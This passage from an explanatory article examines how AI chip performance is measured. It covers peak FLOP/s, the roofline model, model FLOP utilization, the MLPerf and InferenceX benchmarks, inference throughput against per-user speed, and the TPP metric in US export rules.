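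Sparsity can raise the figure again. Nvidia's matrix units since 2020 can skip work when at least two of every four consecutive numbers are zero. This doubles the peak in most formats, but ordinary training doesn't produce zeros in that pattern. For the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips (the generation before Rubin), Nvidia lists 1,440 PFLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity and 1,080 without.

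Readers can't always tell whether a peak figure assumes sparsity. The same rack is rated at 720 PFLOP/s in FP8, which NVIDIA labels "without sparsity" on the page for its own-brand version. But a per-chip table at Wccftech lists 5 PFLOP/s without sparsity and 10 with it, so 72 chips would reach 360 PFLOP/s without sparsity. The label looks wrong, and if it is, a buyer who trusted it would expect twice the real peak without sparsity.

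Changing the number format can reverse a ranking. In FP4 without sparsity, the GB300 rack is 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor, the GB200. In FP64, which scientists use for simulations, NVIDIA rates the older rack at 2,880 TFLOP/s and the newer one at 100.

Google compared figures in different number formats when it announced Ironwood, its tensor processing unit (TPU) for AI, in April 2025. It said that a pod of 9,216 Ironwood chips reached 42.5 exaFLOP/s (1 exaFLOP/s is 10^18 FLOP/s), more than 24 times the 1.7 exaFLOP/s of El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer. But the Ironwood figure is a calculated peak in an 8-bit format, while El Capitan's is a measured rate on a standard test that requires 64-bit arithmetic. El Capitan has about 44,500 AMD chips, each with an 8-bit peak of about 1.96 PFLOP/s, so its total 8-bit peak is about 87 exaFLOP/s, or about twice the pod's.

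Google reasonably quoted an 8-bit figure for Ironwood, since people don't buy it to run 64-bit simulations, but was wrong to divide that figure by another machine's 64-bit figure. Even the corrected ratio doesn't show which machine would train a language model sooner, because neither would reach its peak FLOP/s.

### The roofline model

One reason is that a chip can't do arithmetic on data that hasn't arrived from memory. The roofline model expresses this as a ceiling on speed:

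attainable FLOP/s = the lesser of peak FLOP/s and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves between the chip and its memory. On a graph of speed against intensity, the ceiling slopes upward and then becomes flat, like a roof. The H100's memory bandwidth is 3.35 TB/s, so the corner is at

989 × 10^12 ÷ (3.35 × 10^12) ≈ 295 operations per byte

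Below that intensity memory bandwidth limits the speed, and above it the arithmetic units do.

Some steps in a neural network do too few operations per byte to come near the chip's peak. A common one replaces every negative number with zero. For each 16-bit number, the chip reads two bytes, does one operation and writes two bytes, which gives an intensity of 0.25 operations per byte. At that intensity, the chip can reach at most 0.84 TFLOP/s, less than a thousandth of its peak.

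Matrix multiplication does much better because it uses each number many times. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations. If the chip reads each matrix once and writes the result once, it moves 6n² bytes in a 16-bit format, so the intensity is n ÷ 3 operations per byte. With n = 300, the intensity is 100 and the ceiling is 335 TFLOP/s, about a third of the peak. With n = 4,096, the intensity is about 1,365, and memory no longer limits the speed.

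Training processes thousands of tokens at once, so most of its arithmetic is in large matrix multiplications, where the chip's peak FLOP/s limits speed. When a chip generates text for a single user, memory bandwidth limits speed instead. Peak FLOP/s therefore matters more for training than for many other uses of the same chip.

Peak speed is becoming harder to reach, though, because arithmetic has improved faster than memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted growth curves to 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between the mid-2000s and 2025. FP16 speed doubled every 1.43 years on average, while memory size and bandwidth doubled every 3.29 to 3.41 years. At those rates, peak speed grows about 127-fold in ten years, but bandwidth grows less than 8-fold. A program then needs about 17 times as many operations per byte to reach the peak, and one limited by bandwidth speeds up only as much as the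 bandwidth does.

These averages include some large one-off jumps. Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit numbers in 2016 and matrix units in 2017, which together raised FP16 speed about tenfold. Future chips can't repeat either change. Comparing different number formats can also distort the trend. "Huang's law", a popular claim about GPU progress named after Nvidia's chief executive, compares 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

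### Model FLOP utilization

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of peak FLOP/s that a run turns into arithmetic the model needs. With the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token,

MFU = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (chips × peak FLOP/s)

The length of a run is then

time = training FLOP ÷ (chips × peak FLOP/s × MFU)

The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 needed about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. On 16,384 H100s, the run would take 4.5 days at the full peak, about 11 days at an MFU of 40%, and 22.5 days at 20%. The data sheet lists the same peak in all three cases. At $2 per chip-hour (a round number for illustration), the run at 20% would cost about $9 million more than the run at 40%.

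The storage analogy holds only partly here. Since a training run is a single job of known size, the achieved throughput determines when it finishes, and there is no separate response time to report. Peak FLOP/s does not account for the workload, which lowers the achieved rate for several reasons.

Communication between chips adds to the time a run takes. Groups of chips usually work on different pieces of text, and they have to combine their corrections to the model's parameters before the next step. They can send some of this data while they calculate, but they have to wait for the rest.

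Chips can also sit idle because of how developers divide up a model. If the layers are spread across several groups of chips, like stations on an assembly line, the last group waits at the start of each step and the first group waits later on. With p stages and a batch cut into m pieces, the idle share in the simplest schedule is (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1). Eight stages and 32 pieces give 7 ÷ 39, or 18%. Cutting the batch into more pieces would reduce the waiting, but smaller pieces mean smaller matrices, which can make memory bandwidth the limit again.

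Limited memory also slows training. A chip without room for all the intermediate results of the forward pass can discard some and recompute them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the arithmetic from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. MFU includes only the 6 FLOP required without recomputation, so a run with an MFU of 40% would be using 53% of the peak.

Failures also lengthen a run. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training, or about one every three hours, though the run made progress more than 90% of the time. Engineers usually measure MFU while everything is working, so it leaves out this loss. A run that would take 11.25 days at an MFU of 40% takes 12.5 days if it makes progress 90% of the time. Google Cloud uses the term "goodput" for the rate of useful work after such losses.

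Meta reported an MFU of 38% to 43% for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024, with the lowest figure for very long texts. In 2025 DeepSeek reported two figures for training its V3 model, 43.7% and 38.9%. The difference comes from attention, the calculation that relates each token to the others. The higher figure includes all pairs of tokens, while the lower one leaves out pairs that would relate a token to a later one, which the model has to ignore anyway. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format but divided by the chip's 16-bit peak. Dividing by the 8-bit peak would halve both figures.

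Older figures vary more. Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM language model reported an MFU of 46% for PaLM and estimated 21% for GPT-3. Assuming 40% therefore seems reasonable for a well-run project on H100s, but a less experienced team could easily take twice as long.

MFU is a poor way to rank chips because a higher peak lowers it even if the chip is no faster. In its guide, Google Cloud describes two hypothetical chips, with peaks of 2,500 and 2,000 TFLOP/s, that both reach 1,800 TFLOP/s in a matrix multiplication test. They are equally fast, but the first achieves 72% of its peak and the second 90%. Google Cloud prefers to compare chips by tokens per second per chip, with the model held constant.

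### MLPerf Training

Tokens per second can mislead as well. A developer can raise the rate by using a coarser number format or by processing more text between parameter updates, but the model may then learn less from each token. MLPerf Training, from the same consortium as MLPerf Storage, deals with this by measuring how long a system takes to train a given model to a given quality.

In the benchmark's "closed" division, everyone must train the same model. Luck affects how quickly a model learns, so testers repeat each run, discard the fastest and slowest, and average the rest. MLCommons estimates that results still vary by very roughly 2.5% for image tests and 5% for others. If a run needs fewer passes through the data than the reference version with the same settings, the rules adjust its time to match the expected number of passes.

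The quality target has become more important as vendors move to 4-bit training. In the June 2026 round, MLCommons (2026) saw several FP4 methods, and AMD (2026) used one for the first time in its language-model tests. A method that loses too much accuracy would miss the target no matter how many operations per second the hardware performed.

Rubin made its debut in the next round, on November 16, 2026. NVIDIA (2026) compares its speed per chip with that of Blackwell Ultra:

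| Test | Chips | Rubin's speed relative to Blackwell Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B (language) | 1,024 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss 20B (language) | 64 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (language) | 72 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 70B (fine-tuning) | 72 | 1.5 |
| FLUX.1 (image generation) | 72 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B (reinforcement learning) | 64 | 1.4 |
| DLRMv4 (recommendations) | 128 | 1.4 |

In January, Nvidia had advertised a much larger gain, claiming that Rubin's FP4 training speed was 3.5 times Blackwell's, according to Tom's Hardware. Much of the gap comes from using Blackwell rather than Blackwell Ultra as the baseline. Without sparsity, Blackwell has an FP4 peak of 10 PFLOP/s and Blackwell Ultra has 15, so Rubin's 35 is 3.5 times the first but only 2.3 times the second. The remaining difference, between 2.3 and the measured 1.4 to 2.0, would be expected if some of the work depends on memory or communication.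 The blog post *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) had estimated in January that Rubin would be 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the GB300 on most workloads, close to the measured range.

MLPerf also shows how well extra chips help. On the DeepSeek-V3 test, Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that going from 256 to 1,024 Rubin chips cut the time from 16 minutes to about four, which is almost perfect scaling. The gains shrink in larger clusters. With 1,024 Blackwell Ultra chips the test took about eight minutes in November, and NVIDIA reported 2.02 minutes with 8,192 of them in June. Eight times as many chips were only about four times as fast, so the larger cluster used about twice as much chip time. (The software may have changed between the two rounds, so the comparison is rough.)

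Training therefore has operating points too. A developer can finish sooner by paying for more chip time, so a single training time is hard to interpret without the number of chips. This tradeoff resembles the load-response curve for storage, except that the developer both pays for the machine and waits for the result.

A common criticism of MLPerf is that vendors tune their systems for it. The tests use a few well-known models, and a large vendor can assign engineers to each one. There is some support for this in Nvidia's own account. Nvidia reports that in later runs, which MLCommons has not verified, newer software alone cut Rubin's time on three of the tests. Anyone training those three models would benefit, but a developer with an unusual design might not. Tuning probably matters less for the table above, where the same company tuned both chips, than for a comparison between Nvidia and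 a rival with a smaller software team.

The tests are also so short that they reveal almost nothing about reliability. A two-minute run will rarely have a hardware failure, while a run that lasts months will have hundreds. For the gpt-oss 20B test, MLCommons chose what it calls a "representative sliver" of full training to keep costs down. This is sensible, since few companies would join a benchmark that took a month.

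Participation is also uneven. Google (2026) published ten results in the November round, some on Ironwood and some on Nvidia's chips, but only Nvidia's platform had a result on every test. A buyer interested in a rival chip may not find a result for the kind of model they plan to train.

### When a model doesn't fit the chip

The choice of model can favour one vendor even if nobody tunes anything. Google Cloud's guide cites gpt-oss-120B, a downloadable language model from OpenAI. Its attention calculation works with lists of 64 numbers, a common size in models designed for GPUs. The matrix units in Google's recent TPUs work on 256 × 256 blocks. To fill a block, the chip pads each list with 192 zeros and multiplies those too, which wastes up to three quarters of the arithmetic in that step. Other parts of the model don't have this problem, so the overall slowdown is smaller.

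Google argues that testing TPUs with gpt-oss-120B would wrongly suggest that the hardware is weak. Google rents out TPUs, so it has an interest in saying so, but the argument is right for a developer who is designing a new model and can choose lists of 256. It is wrong for a company that wants to use gpt-oss-120B itself, because the result Google considers unfair is the one that company should care about. Google admits that special software recovers only part of the loss and doesn't bring TPUs up to the speed of GPUs on this model, and that changing the list size would require retraining it.

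The smaller gpt-oss 20B, now one of the MLPerf tests, also uses lists of 64, so a TPU would start that test at a disadvantage it wouldn't have with a model designed for TPUs. Peak FLOP/s has the advantage of not depending on the choice of model.

### The case for peak FLOP/s

Peak FLOP/s is also hard to dispute, and anyone who knows a chip's design can calculate it, even before the chip is on sale. A storage vendor can choose many of the conditions behind an IOPS figure, but the main choices behind peak FLOP/s are the format and whether to assume sparsity, and a vendor can state both in one line of a data sheet. This makes the figure convenient for regulators, and the US export-control measure multiplies a peak rate by the number of bits.

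For some purposes, peak FLOP/s has no good alternative. Del Sozzo and colleagues used theoretical peaks because no benchmark covers every chip released over nearly two decades, and because a benchmark would mix the effects of arithmetic and memory, which they wanted to separate. They acknowledge that real programs may not reach these speeds.

The peak is most useful for comparing similar chips. If two chips achieve the same MFU on a job, the ratio of their peaks is the ratio of their speeds. Rubin and Blackwell Ultra come from the same company and run much the same software. Rubin has the higher FP4 peak and was faster on all seven tests, though by less than the ratio of the peaks suggested. Relying on peaks to choose between a GPU and a TPU would be much riskier, especially for a model designed for one of them.

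A peak can also rule out a plan, much as an advertised IOPS figure can rule out a drive. The 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP run can't finish in less than 4.5 days on 16,384 H100s in a 16-bit format, so a developer with a four-day deadline needs more chips, faster chips or a lower-precision format. If the deadline is two weeks, the peak isn't enough to tell whether the run will finish on time, because it would meet the deadline at an MFU of 40% and miss it by more than a week at 20%. A developer who has trained a similar model on similar chips can use the MFU from that run. Anyone else should measure MFU in a short trial of the actual model before renting the whole cluster.

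## Inference: throughput per chip against speed per user

Response time also matters in inference, where thousands of people may be waiting for the same group of chips. The provider wants as many tokens as possible from each chip, while users want their answers quickly.

### Prefill and decode

A language model answers a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results for each token in the key-value cache. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

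Arithmetic usually limits prefill, while memory bandwidth limits decode when few users share the chip. For example, a model with 70 billion parameters in an 8-bit format stores each parameter in one byte and needs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. In the prefill of an 8,000-token prompt, the chip can apply each parameter to all 8,000 tokens, so it does up to 16,000 operations per byte it reads. In decode for a single user, it reads every parameter to produce one token, so it does only 2 operations per byte. By the roofline model, an H100 needs about 590 operations per byte to reach its 8-bit peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s.

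Users also notice the phases separately. Time to first token is the wait before the answer begins, which includes prefill and any time in a queue. Time per output token is the average gap between tokens after that. Interactivity is the inverse of this gap, so 20 ms per token is 50 tokens per second. For an answer of n tokens,

response time = time to first token + (n − 1) × time per output token

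If the first token takes one second and each later one takes 20 ms, a 500-token answer takes about 11 seconds.

### The ceiling for one user

Since the chip has to read all 70 GB of parameters for each token, its memory bandwidth sets a ceiling on decode speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The table applies this to three Nvidia chips. The H20 is a version that Nvidia designed for China under US export rules.

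| Chip | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Decode ceiling (tokens/s) | 8-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | Shortest prefill of 8,000 tokens (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.35 | 48 | 1,979 | 0.6 |
| H20 | 4.0 | 57 | 296 | 3.8 |
| H200 | 4.8 | 69 | 1,979 | 0.6 |

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's peak arithmetic rate, but its decode ceiling is about 20% higher. Which chip finishes sooner depends on the answer's length. If both ran at these limits after an 8,000-token prompt, the H100 would finish a 300-token answer in 6.8 seconds and the H20 in 9.0. For a 3,000-token answer, the H100 would take 63 seconds and the H20 56. The two would take the same time at about 950 tokens, and models that reason at length before they answer often generate more than that.

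Among other things, the calculation ignores the key-value cache, which the chip also has to read and which grows with the text. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the cache takes up about 164 KB per token in an 8-bit format, or 16 GB for 100,000 tokens. Reading those 16 GB as well would lower the H200's ceiling from 69 tokens per second to 56.

Some techniques raise the limit on speed per user. Providers often split a model across several chips, which read their shares of the parameters in parallel. With a mixture-of-experts model, the chips read only the active parameters. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, so one reading of the large model's parameters can yield more than one token. Some models draft their own tokens, which engineers call multi-token prediction.

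The ceiling also ignores fixed delays, which matter most at high speeds. One of the *InferenceX Articles* from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, considers a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips and a combined bandwidth of 64 TB/s. Generating a token with the model GLM-5 in a 4-bit format requires reading about 21 GB, so the ceiling is about 3,000 tokens per second. The fastest result with ordinary software was 256 tokens per second. For each token, the chips run many small programs one after another, and starting and stopping each one takes time. TileRT, which merges them into one continuous program, reached 494 tokens per second in an 8-bit format, still only about a third of the ceiling for that format. These delays matter much less for the 70-billion-parameter model above, because reading its parameters alone takes 15 to 21 ms per token.

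### Batching

A chip that has read the parameters for one user can use them for others at almost no extra cost. Serving software therefore groups requests into a batch and generates one token for each of them per pass. The chip reads the parameters once per pass, plus each user's cache. If every user of an H200 has 8,000 tokens of text, the same model gives these upper limits:

| Users in the batch | Data read per pass (GB) | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s per chip |
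|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 67 | 67 |
| 8 | 80 | 60 | 477 |
| 32 | 112 | 43 | 1,372 |
| 50 | 136 | 35 | 1,771 |

Going from one user to 50 multiplies the chip's output by 26 and roughly halves each user's speed. The curve resembles the load-response curve for storage, but a storage request mostly waits in a queue, while inference requests in a batch advance together at a slower pace. Inference requests can also queue, which lengthens the time to first token.

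The H200's 141 GB of memory has room for little more than 50 such users. The H100's 80 GB has room for only seven, and each gets at most 42 tokens per second. The H200 can serve 32 users at about that speed. The two chips have the same peak FLOP/s, and the H200's bandwidth is only 1.4 times as high, but its larger memory lets it serve more than four times as many users.

The H20's slow arithmetic also starts to matter with larger batches. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so an H20 can't generate more than about 2,100 tokens per second from this model, however many users share it. The limit for an H100 is about 14,000, although a provider would need to combine the memory of many chips to approach it. The H20 is therefore faster than the H100 for one user but much slower for a large batch of short texts.

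Measured systems show the same tradeoff. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites two November results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system generated 48,929 tokens per second, or 31.9 per user, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five requests, it generated 804 tokens per second, or 160.9 per user, and nine requests in ten received their first token within 0.2 seconds.

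### InferenceX

InferenceX, which SemiAnalysis launched as InferenceMAX in October 2025, measures this tradeoff for many chips. For each combination of chip, model, number format and serving software, it varies the number of simultaneous requests and records tokens per second per chip and per user. The best results for a chip form a frontier, where no tested setup of that chip raises one rate without lowering the other.

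According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, the benchmark now covers Nvidia chips from the A100 to Vera Rubin, three AMD chips, Google's Ironwood and OpenAI's Jalapeño. It uses only models with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K3 and gpt-oss-120B. In the original tests, prompts and answers have fixed lengths, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out.

The points on a frontier usually come from differently configured systems, whereas the curve for a storage array describes one installed system under varying load. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, explain that engineers split the model across chips differently for small and large batches. Many also run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, because a long prompt would otherwise interrupt the answers in progress. For long prompts and large batches, most of the groups do prefill, and for fast answers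 most do decode. A provider may therefore have to reconfigure the system to move along the frontier.

The February 2026 results show how much a chip's lead can depend on the speed required. Patel and colleagues compared Nvidia's Blackwell generation with the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, on DeepSeek-R1. Blackwell produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar at 40 tokens per second per user, and 65 times as many at 116. In 2024, Nvidia's chief executive had promised a gain of up to 30 times. The measured gain per dollar was smaller than that at 40 tokens per second and larger at 116.

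The largest ratios depend partly on the speed chosen for the comparison. At 116 tokens per second, the H100 is probably close to its maximum speed, where it serves very few users and its output per chip is tiny, which makes the ratio huge. At a slightly higher speed, the H100 could not be compared at all. A provider that doesn't need such speeds would gain far less from the newer chips. Number formats also contribute. Per chip, the GB300 rack generated up to 100 times as many tokens as the H100 when the rack used 4-bit numbers and the H100 used 8-bit ones, but up to 65 times as many when both used 8-bit numbers.

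One system's lead over another can also shrink as the required speed per user rises. The GB200 rack and the eight-chip B200 server use the same Blackwell processors, but the rack connects 72 of them with fast links. At 60 tokens per second per user, each chip in the rack generated almost three times as many tokens as one in the server. At 130 tokens per second, the rack had almost no advantage, and its tokens cost more. Batches at that speed are small enough for eight chips to handle, so linking 72 adds little.

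Some chips can't reach certain speeds. In the 8-bit DeepSeek-R1 tests, AMD's MI325X covered 13 to 35 tokens per second per user, and Nvidia's H200 covered 30 to 90. A service that promises 50 tokens per second per user couldn't use the MI325X in that setup, whatever the chip's maximum throughput.

Software also moves the frontier. Multi-token prediction cut the cost of running a GB300 rack at 150 tokens per second per user from about $2.35 to about $0.11 per million tokens. AMD nearly doubled throughput in one 4-bit configuration in under two months without changing the chip. So a result from last year may be a poor measure of what the same hardware can do now.

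SemiAnalysis sells research to the chip industry, and both Nvidia and AMD support the benchmark. Nvidia lent systems for it, and engineers from both companies helped tune the software. As with MLPerf Training, this tuning could favour companies that can spare more engineers. The code and logs are public, so a buyer with the same hardware can repeat a test.

A more serious weakness of the February tests was that the prompts were random tokens, so the software could never reuse the cache from an earlier request. Patel and colleagues regarded the results as a baseline and expected real services to do at least as well.

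### AgentX and the first token

In August 2026 SemiAnalysis added AgentX, a workload based on coding agents. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (*AgentX*, 2026) recorded 393 sessions in which the firm's staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The benchmark replaces the text of these sessions but keeps the lengths, pauses and pattern of repetition. In the tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens.

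Most of that input repeats earlier turns of the session, so performance depends heavily on whether the cache is still in fast memory. The B300, which has 50% more memory than the B200, had 91% of the input in fast memory with 384 sessions running. The B200 had only 73% with 196 sessions. Nexithon Technologies reports a similar test by the storage vendor WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius. Without shared storage for the cache, 60% of the prefill work repeated earlier calculations. Adding that storage multiplied output per GPU-hour by 3.7. WEKA has an obvious interest in this result, but the result is consistent with the AgentX measurements.

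Long inputs also make the time to first token more important. One change to the serving software SGLang raised output throughput on AgentX by 141% and cut the longest gaps between tokens by 97%, but the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds. A graph of throughput against interactivity would show only an improvement. Quilici and colleagues say that in most live agent services, 90% of first tokens arrive within a limit between 0.2 and 5 seconds, so both versions would be far too slow for those services at that load.

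SemiAnalysis has tried to combine the two delays by dividing output tokens by total response time. Suppose an answer has 413 tokens and streams at 50 tokens per second. The combined figure is 49 tokens per second if the first token takes 0.2 seconds, and 31 if it takes 5 seconds. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* warns that this measure penalizes slow first tokens whether or not they matter to the product, and advises buyers to check the separate curves too.

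The ranking of chips on AgentX changes with the model as well as the speed. On Kimi K3, AMD's MI355X with AMD's own software beat the GB300 rack per dollar at total response times between 40 and 60 seconds. On Qwen3.5, Nvidia's chips did more than 20 times better than AMD's at 90 tokens per second per user when both used SGLang. A single ranking is therefore unlikely to help a buyer who hasn't chosen a model.

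### MLPerf Inference and MLPerf Endpoints

MLPerf Inference, from the same consortium as MLPerf Training, sets response-time limits in advance and reports the throughput within them, except in its offline scenario. There, the tester makes all the requests available at the start and measures how fast the system processes them. In the server scenario, requests arrive at random times, and the system has to meet limits on how long the first token and later tokens take. The interactive scenario tightens those limits. For DeepSeek-R1, NVIDIA says the interactive scenario requires five times the server scenario's minimum token rate and a time to first token 1.3 times shorter.

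NVIDIA gives results per chip for its GB300 rack on DeepSeek-R1 in two rounds about six months apart:

| Scenario | Version 5.1 (tokens/s per chip) | Version 6.0, April 2026 (tokens/s per chip) |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | 5,842 | 9,821 |
| Server | 2,907 | 8,064 |

In the earlier round, throughput under the server limits was half the offline figure. In the later round, on the same hardware, it was only 18% below the offline figure. A provider who planned a chat service from the offline figure would have bought half the chips it needed in the first case and about 82% of them in the second.

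The interactive result, 250,634 tokens per second, is harder to interpret because NVIDIA lists it without the number of chips. If one rack of 72 chips produced it, each chip generated about 3,500 tokens per second, but if four racks did, each generated about 870. System size matters for rankings too. In the September round, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), AMD led both the offline and server tests of DeepSeek-R1 with a cluster of 512 chips, while NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 entries used 288.

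Three scenarios give at most three operating points, so MLCommons has started a second benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, which reports whole curves. MLCommons (2026) draws them as steps instead of smooth lines because a system may run out of memory between two measured points and never reach the speeds a smooth line would show. Patel and colleagues, however, estimated some costs by interpolating between measurements. Steps are safer for a buyer, but they can understate the performance of a system that its vendor tested at only a few points.

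In November, NVIDIA (2026) used Endpoints to claim that Vera Rubin delivers more than ten times the throughput per kilowatt of the GB300, at a minimum of 50 tokens per second per user. The comparison uses Kimi K3:

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 | 48 |
| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens/s, whole system | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens/s per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Time to first token, 90th percentile (s) | 4.7 | 2.3 |
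| Power (kW) | 100.9 | 60 |

From these figures, the advantage is 11 times per kilowatt and 28 times per chip. NVIDIA published the conditions with the claim, as storage engineers ask. Under those conditions, both systems meet the same minimum speed, but the Vera Rubin system takes twice as long to begin an answer. A provider that promises a first token within three seconds would have to run Vera Rubin at a different point on its curve, where the advantage is presumably smaller.

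Some organizations prefer to report one number that already accounts for response-time limits. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) reports agents per megawatt, the largest number of coding agents a system can serve per megawatt while meeting set response-time targets. This number is useful to a company with similar targets, but a company with stricter ones can't tell from it how many agents it could serve.

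People who estimate the capacity of the whole industry have a better reason to want a single figure, because they can't add up curves. Epoch AI has built an index for this purpose, based on memory and communication as well as FLOP/s (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 chip has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on the index's agent workloads, but only 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP/s. The choice of measure also changes the estimated growth. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that capacity measured in computing power grew only 2.6 times that year.

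### Fast modes

Some providers sell different points on the curve at different prices. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it also offered a "fast mode" that ran the same model about 2.5 times faster for 6 to 12 times the price. Patel and colleagues argue that smaller batches are enough to explain fast mode, without the new hardware that some users guessed it needed. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 on B200 chips costs about $0.56 per million output tokens at 50 tokens per second per user, and about $4 at 125 tokens per second, so the same 2.5-fold speedup costs about seven times as much. DeepSeek-R1 is a different model on different chips, so this shows only that the explanation is plausible.

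Faster generation can be worth the higher price. Suppose a programmer waits while an agent generates 30,000 tokens. At DeepSeek-R1's estimated costs, the slower setting takes ten minutes and costs 1.7 cents, and the faster one takes four minutes and costs 12 cents. Most employers would pay ten cents to save six minutes of a programmer's time. Patel and colleagues make a similar argument about machines. If a $3.3 million rack sits idle while the agent using it generates tokens, a company with a faster agent needs fewer racks.

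Fast modes don't always need different chips. Xiaomi and Z.ai both use TileRT to sell high-speed versions of their models, and SemiAnalysis reports that they run it on part of their existing clusters. The version that it tested handles only one request at a time on each eight-chip server. With 8,000-token prompts it delivered 340 tokens per second to its single user, but 160 per chip. A GB300 system with ordinary software delivered 154 to each user and about 240 per chip. (The per-chip figures count input tokens as well as output, so they look high next to the speed per user.)

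But prices don't follow the curve exactly. Patel and colleagues list two providers of DeepSeek-R1. Crusoe served it at 36 tokens per second for $5.40 per million output tokens, and Nebius served it at 167 tokens per second for $6. Nebius used a 4-bit format, which lowers the cost and may slightly reduce quality. Competition and better software can also narrow the price gap, so a customer can't work out a provider's operating point from its price.

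### Work that nobody waits for

Plain throughput is the right measure when nobody is waiting for any individual answer. Suppose a company wants a 500-token summary of each of a million documents by Monday morning, which comes to 500 million output tokens. At the H200 limits above, ignoring prefill, ten chips each handling 50 requests at a time would need about eight hours. The same chips handling one request at a time would need almost nine days. Each summary would finish faster once started, but that doesn't help a company that needs the whole set.

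MLPerf's offline scenario fits this kind of job, and the buyer doesn't need a response time alongside the throughput figure. They do need to know the workload, because a throughput measured on short prompts won't apply to documents of 50,000 tokens, where prefill takes much longer and fewer caches fit in memory. They also need to know whether the figure counts input tokens. If each request has 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, the vendor of a system that generates 1,000 tokens per second can advertise 9,000 by counting both.

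Quilici and colleagues also list very long-running agents among the uses where latency doesn't matter. This is true only if the deadline is loose. An agent's steps usually depend on each other, like the shop checkout's reads in the storage example, so running many requests at once can't make up for slow tokens. An agent that has to generate two million tokens in sequence needs about 19 hours at 30 tokens per second, and less than four at 150.

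## US chip export rules: from one number to several, and back

The US government also uses peak arithmetic rates to help decide which AI chips companies may sell to China. It wants to keep Chinese companies and the Chinese military from training and running advanced models on American hardware, so exporters need a licence for the most powerful chips. Officials reviewing a shipment can't know what the buyer will run on the chips, so the rules rely on the capabilities listed in data sheets. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the rules, has changed the numbers it uses several times since 2022, and Nvidia has twice redesigned its chips to comply.

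### TPP and performance density

The main number is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-adds, in trillions per second. Each of these counts as two operations, hence the 2. In plainer words, TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* describes TPP as peak dense throughput multiplied by bit length. "Dense" means without sparsity, so a vendor's choice of whether to assume sparsity doesn't affect the result. For Nvidia's H200, the 8-bit and 16-bit peaks give the same TPP:

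1,979 × 8 = 15,832

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

Multiplying by the bit length cancels the usual speed gain from shorter numbers. If the results still differ, the highest one counts. For example, Rubin's 16-bit rate gives 64,000, but its 8-bit rate gives 140,000. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200 because their arithmetic rates are the same, although the H100's memory is smaller and slower.

The other measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only processor silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so a maker can't lower the density by adding silicon from an older process. The H200's processor measures 814 mm², which gives a density of about 19.

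### Earlier rules for computers

From 1991 to 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security rated computers by a single number, Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. The bureau's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains why it dropped this measure. As processors changed, CTP came to overstate the performance of machines built from ordinary processors relative to vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers. Some calculations also required confidential design details, and even experts who had those details sometimes disagreed about the result.

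Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), the replacement, is a weighted sum of the peak 64-bit rates of a computer's processors. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The 0.9 comes from the share of peak speed that vector machines reached on relevant programs, so it works like a fixed, very rough MFU.

Even this simple measure requires a judgement about how processors work together. In one of the guide's examples, a Cray supercomputer with 1,024 AMD processors has an APP of about 1.6. A cluster of 256 ordinary servers, each with four equally fast processors, has the same total peak speed but an APP of 0.006. The exporter adds up all the Cray's processors because a specially designed network connects them, but counts only one of the cluster's servers because Ethernet connects them, so the ratings differ by a factor of 256.

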